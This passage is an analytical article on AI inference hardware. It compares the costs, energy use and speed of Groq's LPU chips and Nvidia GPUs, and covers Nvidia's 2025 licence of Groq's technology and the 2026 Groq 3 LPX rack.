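Patel and Nishball's comparison of full systems includes Nvidia's large profit margin but counts Groq's hardware at cost. They justify this by arguing that Groq and the GPU services were selling the same product, and Groq did not have to buy its chips at a markup. This is the right way to compare who could charge less per token, but it doesn't show which design is cheaper to build or help a customer who wants to own the hardware. TinyML's *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* reports that a card with one LPU was on sale for about $20,000. At that price, 576 cards would cost about $11.5 million.

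A blog post on 01.me from the same month shows how much the margin matters. It compares the cost of hardware for each token per second of capacity on Llama 2 70B, with 128 users sharing 652 LPUs:

| Assumed prices | LPUs | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Sale prices ($6,000 per LPU, $30,000 per H100) | $61 | $70 |
| Production costs ($1,000 per LPU, $2,000 per H100) | $10.20 | $4.70 |

Groq is slightly cheaper when both companies take a profit, and about twice as expensive when neither does. The LPU prices are guesses, and at TinyML's price of $20,000, the $61 estimate would rise to about $200. The estimate also favours Groq by assuming that all 128 users still get 500 tokens per second and by leaving out the host computers.

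Groq's chip, however, dates from 2019, while the H100 dates from 2022 and uses a much more advanced process. The comparison therefore understates what the LPU design could do with equal manufacturing. Patel and Nishball acknowledged this and thought Groq's planned 4-nanometre chip could change the economics significantly, although Nvidia was about to announce a new generation of its own.

### Groq's case on cost

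Groq's claim of a tenth of the cost cannot refer to the price of the hardware. The Next Platform noted that a server with eight H100s cost over $400,000, so 576 LPUs would have to sell for $40,000, or $69 each, including the chassis and networking. Its writer suspected that Groq was comparing energy use, and in the later article suggested that it was comparing the prices of online services.

Groq said its own system used 1 to 3 joules per token and Nvidia's used 10 to 30. Groq's figure for its own system is plausible only if many people use it at once. At 215 watts per chip, the rated maximum, 576 chips draw 124 kilowatts. With one user receiving 315 tokens per second, each token would use almost 400 joules. The system would have to serve about 130 users at that speed to reach 3 joules per token.

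Raghavan, Arsovski and Maheshwari (2024) make the company's fullest argument in *The Groq® LPU™, AI Inference Technology, Delivers More Energy Efficiency Than GPUs*. They write that fetching a bit from HBM takes about 6 picojoules, while fetching it from on-chip SRAM takes 0.3. They conclude that LPUs are up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs and that running costs are lower by about the same factor.

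Batching removes most of SRAM's energy advantage. By Raghavan and colleagues' figures, reading the 8-bit weights of Llama 2 70B takes 3.4 joules from HBM and 0.17 from SRAM. But a GPU that serves 64 users with each reading uses only 0.05 joules per token to read the weights, about the same as an LPU system with a batch size of 3. Electricity is also only part of the total cost, and the researchers do not discuss the price of the extra chips, host computers and racks.

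In March 2024 Groq went further and said that the trade-off between throughput and speed per user "doesn't exist for LPUs". This is partly true, because adding users to a pipeline slows no one down as long as some groups of chips would otherwise be idle. But the KV caches of 72 long Mixtral conversations fill the memory.

At that limit, the $0.27 price looks feasible, though with a thin margin. If all 72 users continuously received 500 tokens per second, the system would earn about $35 an hour. Electricity for the chips would cost about $12 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The remaining $23 an hour, or $200,000 a year, would have to cover the hardware, the building and the staff. In February 2024 new users paid nothing, and Ross told VentureBeat that Groq had not yet set up billing.

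So the early service was subsidised, whatever a full system might have earned. In 2023 Groq had sales of as little as $3.4 million and a net loss of $88.3 million, according to financial documents seen by Forbes. Ross told Fortune (2024) that the company would "get every dollar back" on the hardware it deployed. A year later he said that every workload covered its operating costs and that the hardware paid for itself in two to four years, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* (2025). Investor documents described by Sacra show the cloud business still losing money in 2025, with revenue of just over $40 million and expenses of more than $64 million. Ross's claims and these figures could both be true if the expenses include the cost of expansion, but the documents do not support the idea that Groq's tokens were ten times cheaper to produce.

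### Chips without Korean memory or Taiwanese packaging

Groq had a clearer advantage in supply. In 2023 and 2024 Nvidia could not make enough GPUs to meet demand, partly because HBM and the advanced packaging that attaches it were scarce. The LPU needed neither, and GlobalFoundries made it in New York State on an established process, while the H100's memory came from South Korea and its processor and packaging from Taiwan.

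Sources disagree about where the finished chips were packaged. Patel and Nishball say the United States, while the trade publication EE Times says Canada. Canada is more likely. Groq described the silicon as made "in the US", but Raghavan and colleagues write that the LPU and its systems are "designed, fabricated, and assembled in North America", and the company would be unlikely to choose that phrase if all the work took place in one country.

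Ross expected the simpler supply chain to let Groq grow quickly. In November 2023 he said Groq could deploy 100,000 LPUs within a year and a million within two. The Saudi installation he described in July 2025 had about 20,000, which Groq had set up in only 51 days. Groq cut its 2025 revenue forecast from more than $2 billion to about $500 million and, according to Sacra, blamed a lack of data-centre capacity.

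## Nvidia's licence and the Groq 3 LPX system of 2026

On 24 December 2025 Groq (2025) announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, its largest competitor. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still use the technology and license it to others. Groq's president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia along with Jonathan Ross and other staff. Groq remained an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service running.

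Groq did not state a price, and the figure of about $20 billion comes from CNBC. Judging by the link in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025), Reuters carried the CNBC report as news that Nvidia was buying Groq. Later coverage, such as Wheatley's *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (2026), treats the $20 billion as payment for the licence and includes the hiring of Ross and Madra in the deal. The sum is about 40 times the revenue Groq had forecast for 2025, so Nvidia was presumably paying more for the design and the engineers than for the existing business.

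Groq's announcement did not mention the 4-nanometre chip it had been planning. Nvidia presented a new LPU, the LP30, on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the agreement. That is far too little time to design a processor, so Groq must have done most of the work beforehand, and the LP30 may well be the planned chip or a descendant of it. Nvidia's technical posts don't show whether it is either, because they give neither the manufacturing process nor the foundry.

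Accounts also differ on who supplies the chip. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), written live during a conference talk, reports that Nvidia buys the chips from Groq and is still developing its own LPUs. Wheatley describes the LP30 as an Nvidia chip built with licensed technology. Wheatley's version fits better with Nvidia's announcement, which lists Groq among the system's future customers.

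### The new chip and rack

The Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 LP30 chips in 32 liquid-cooled trays. Nvidia designed it to work beside the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 of its newest GPUs. The table compares Nvidia's figures with those for Groq's first generation.

| | First-generation LPU | Groq 3 LPX |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM per chip | 230 MB | 500 MB |
| SRAM bandwidth per chip | 51 TB/s (2020 paper) or "up to 80" (Groq's brief) | 150 TB/s |
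| Links per chip | 11 in use, 100 Gb/s each | 96, 112 Gb/s each |
| Link bandwidth per chip, both directions | 0.28 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s |
| Chips per rack | 72 | 256 |
| SRAM per rack | 17 GB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth per rack | 3.7 to 5.8 PB/s | 40 PB/s |
| Link bandwidth per rack | 20 TB/s | 640 TB/s |

One LPX rack has almost as much memory as the eight racks that ran Llama 2 70B in 2024. Most of the gain per rack comes from fitting in more chips, since each chip has only about twice the memory of its predecessor. The links between chips improved ninefold per chip. That makes sense because, in tests on Groq's older racks, exchanging results between chips seems to have taken up much of the time for each token.

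The 40 PB/s figure is rounded, since 256 chips at 150 TB/s each give 38.4 PB/s. Nvidia does not explain how it arrived at 150 TB/s. On the first chip, the streams could deliver data to the matrix units at only about a fifth of the rate inside the SRAM, so 150 TB/s probably shouldn't be taken as the rate at which data reaches the matrix units on the new chip.

The compiler still schedules operations in advance. Work still moves in vectors of 320 bytes through matrix, vector and switch units, and each chip still forwards data for its neighbours without hardware flow control. In an August 2026 post, Nvidia describes how the compiler overlaps arithmetic with communication. After computing 320 columns of a result, a chip sends them immediately while it works on the next 320, and the receiving chip uses them on the cycle they arrive. This overlap matters most with few users, because the pieces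 of data are then so small that setting up a transfer can take longer than sending it.

Nvidia also uses the schedule to manage power. The schedule shows in advance when the chips will need more power, so the rack can request more current from its regulators before demand rises. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Nvidia's engineers said this reduced voltage droop by 60%.

The LPUs can now access DRAM, but their working memory is still SRAM, which must hold the weights and data in active use. Each tray can have up to 256 GB of DRAM attached through what Nvidia calls fabric expansion logic and another 128 GB through the host processor. The maximum per rack is about 12 TB, almost a hundred times the SRAM capacity. Nvidia gives no bandwidth figure for the DRAM.

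### Dividing a request between GPUs and LPUs

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention step compares the current token with the earlier ones, using the KV cache. The feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms each token's result separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are alternative FFNs. The FFNs hold most of the weights, while attention needs the KV cache, which grows with each conversation.

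Nvidia's main scheme, attention–FFN disaggregation, splits every layer between these two parts:

1. The GPUs process the whole prompt and build the KV cache, which stays in their memory.
2. To produce a token, the GPUs carry out the attention step of the first layer.
3. They send the result, a single vector of intermediate values, to the LPX rack.
4. The LPUs run the FFN, or the experts chosen for this token, with weights already in SRAM, and send a vector back.
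5. The GPUs start on the attention step of the next layer. After the last layer, the system has its next token and begins again.

Llama 3.1 70B's KV cache takes up 328 kB per token at 16 bits, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 33 GB. An LPX rack that ran the whole model would also need 70 GB for the weights at 8 bits, which would leave room in its SRAM for one such conversation. If the GPUs keep the caches, that SRAM is freed and the number of conversations no longer depends on it.

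Little data crosses between the racks. With 80 layers and a 16 kB vector in each direction, each token requires 160 transfers totalling 2.6 MB. At 400 tokens per second, that is about 1 GB/s per user, a modest load for a modern network.

Delay is the more serious problem. At 400 tokens per second, each token has to be ready in 2.5 milliseconds. That leaves less than 16 microseconds per transfer, and the computing has to fit into the same time. In its August post, Nvidia mentions an exchange only for each "full-attention" layer. Some models also have layers that use only a short stretch of preceding text, and these could presumably stay on the LPUs, which would avoid some of the transfers.

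The two machines also differ in timing. The LPUs run on a fixed schedule, but the GPUs' finishing times vary. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia put an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, between them to handle the difference. Each rack would also stand idle while the other worked, so Nvidia divides the users into micro-batches. The GPUs can then handle attention for some users while the LPUs run the FFNs for others. This keeps the hardware busy but doesn't shorten the wait for any one user.

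Moving the KV cache to the GPUs solves the problem of many long conversations, but the weights stay in SRAM, and a very large model needs many chips to hold them. A model with 2 trillion weights, the size Nvidia uses in its projections, takes up 1 TB even at four bits per weight. That would fill the memory of about eight LPX racks, or 2,000 chips, and eight bits per weight would require twice as many.

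In one of two other arrangements Nvidia offers, the GPUs process the prompt and pass the KV cache to the LPUs, which then produce the whole answer. This needs only one handover per turn of the conversation, but the cache again has to fit in SRAM. Usami and colleagues had calculated the benefits of pairing an older GroqRack with an A100 in this way.

The LPUs and GPUs can instead share the work of speculative decoding, with the LPUs running a small draft model and the GPUs running the large one. Each machine keeps its own cache, and they exchange only the proposed tokens and the corrections. This avoids storing the large model in SRAM, but the gain depends on how often the large model accepts the drafts.

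### The 3,431 tokens per second

The best evidence for the speed of LPX comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested a system in one of Nvidia's own data centres. The system ran Gemma 4 31B, a model that uses all 31 billion of its weights for every token. Nvidia reports in its August post that the median speed for one user was 3,431 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens. With 10,000 tokens it was 3,382, so the longer context did not slow the system down.

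The GroqRack at Argonne took 3 milliseconds per token with a model of 7 billion weights, while the LPX took 0.29 milliseconds with a model more than four times that size. Nvidia (2026) claims the LPX is four times as fast as the nearest alternative, but doesn't name that alternative. ServeTheHome's reporter thought it was Cerebras's CS-3.

Reading the weights takes very little of the 0.29 milliseconds. At 16 bits they occupy 62 GB, which the rack could read in under 2 microseconds at its full SRAM bandwidth, or in about 8 microseconds if the streams deliver only a fifth of that bandwidth. Most of the remaining time probably goes into working through the layers in order and combining partial results from many chips. More SRAM bandwidth would therefore help little. Nvidia's explanation of the result is mostly about communication.

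Nvidia also ran a set of coding questions, SPEED-Bench, with the same model. The median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran at more than 5,520. On a machine with fixed timing, the speed should not depend on the subject. Speculative decoding probably explains the difference, since code is often easier to predict than ordinary prose and more of the drafted tokens would be correct. If so, some of the measured speed comes from software that GPUs can also use.

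The test shows less about Nvidia's main scheme. Gemma's weights fill no more than half of the rack's SRAM, and Nvidia attributes the speed to spreading both the weights and the KV cache across the LPUs. The system therefore probably did not pass work back and forth with GPUs at each layer, which it would have to do for a much larger model.

Speed for one user also doesn't show how many users can share the rack. At Hot Chips, Nvidia reported 11,000 tokens per second per rack on Gemma 4, according to ServeTheHome. If this is the total for all users, the rack can serve only about three people at once at the speed Artificial Analysis measured.

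### The claim of 35 times the throughput per megawatt

Nvidia's most prominent performance claim is that Vera Rubin GPUs and LPX together deliver up to 35 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, a rack from its earlier Blackwell generation. The comparison assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights, prompts of 400,000 tokens and 400 tokens per second for each user.

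This is a projection, and Nebius, the first cloud company to order the system, describes it as one. For a similar chart in August, Nvidia used a hypothetical version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scaled up to 2 trillion weights.

The choice of 400 tokens per second favours LPX. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, August 2026) gives results for GLM-5.1, a model with 744 billion weights. With conventional software, the fastest result on the GB300, the GB200's successor, was 256 tokens per second with short prompts and 181 with prompts of 8,000 tokens. A larger model with prompts fifty times as long would put a much heavier load on the older GB200. A GPU rack running near its maximum speed serves very few users, so almost any system that can easily reach that speed will look many times as efficient.

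The 35-fold figure also includes improvements in Nvidia's GPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that Nvidia claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 for Vera Rubin without any LPUs, on coding tasks with 140,000 tokens of context. The two ratios have different baselines and workloads, so dividing one by the other would not show how much the LPUs add. Nvidia's revenue projections allow a fairer comparison because both use the GB200 as the baseline. They give up to 5 times the revenue per megawatt with the new GPUs alone and up to 10 times with LPX, so by Nvidia's estimate the LPUs double the revenue. That estimate depends on token prices that Nvidia also estimated, with faster tokens selling for more.

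### Production and the first customer

Nvidia announced on 24 August 2026 that LPX was in full production. It named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt the system, with Groq to follow. Nebius wrote that LPX "will run" on its Token Factory service, at first with a limited choice of models. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*, citing CNBC, gave the date as later in 2026.

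It is unclear whether Nebius had LPX running for customers by early December. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported in November that late data centres were holding the company back, which could affect the LPX launch date.

### What fast tokens cost in 2026

Shan and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, found that GPUs produce far fewer tokens in total when an operator tunes them to serve each user faster. As the speed per user rose from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, the output of each GPU fell from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. One GPU could therefore serve about 236 users at the slowest speed, but at the fastest, each user needed more than one GPU.

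If a GPU costs $3 per hour, a round figure for illustration, a million tokens cost about 14 cents at the slow setting and $4.17 at the fast one. Users who want ten times the speed have to pay about thirty times as much per token, unless other hardware can provide that speed more cheaply.

In early 2024, GPU services saw no market for tokens at ten times the usual price. Shan and colleagues think this has changed, because customers now buy the "fast modes" that AI companies sell at a premium. They report that OpenAI is evaluating both Cerebras's machines and Nvidia's LPUs. The demand for speed comes partly from agents. People gain little from text that arrives faster than they can read it, but an agent that writes code may produce thousands of tokens in one step and has to finish that step before starting the next. Nvidia calculates that 5,000 tokens take 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second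 and about 1.5 seconds at the speed of the Gemma test.

Nebius, which buys from Nvidia and sells the service, promises developers the "lowest token cost" along with the speed, but it has published no figures to support this. Nvidia's own curves, as ServeTheHome describes them, also cast doubt on the promise. Shifting more work to LPUs raises speed per user by up to five times compared with Rubin GPUs alone, but it lowers total output per watt. Nvidia advises customers to keep batch jobs on GPUs. LPX could still be the cheapest source of tokens at speeds that GPUs can barely reach.

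GPUs may get faster at this too. Shan and colleagues calculate that eight B200 GPUs have enough memory bandwidth to run GLM-5 at about 3,000 tokens per second for one user, but real systems are far slower. They spend much of their time starting and synchronising thousands of small programs for each token. A system called TileRT compiles the whole decode phase into one program that stays on the GPU, with much of the schedule worked out in advance, as on an LPU. It reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s with short prompts, nearly twice the best conventional result.

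TileRT serves one request at a time, supports only a few models, and needs considerable engineering work for each new model. But the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for their fast services, on the same kind of GPUs they had before.

Shan and colleagues see this flexibility as the main argument against dedicated chips. The owner of a GPU cluster can move machines between fast and ordinary service from hour to hour. A company that buys LPX racks fixes the proportion of fast to ordinary service when it orders them, and changing it means months of moving racks and cables. If it buys too many, expensive hardware stands idle, and if it buys too few, it turns away the customers who pay the most.
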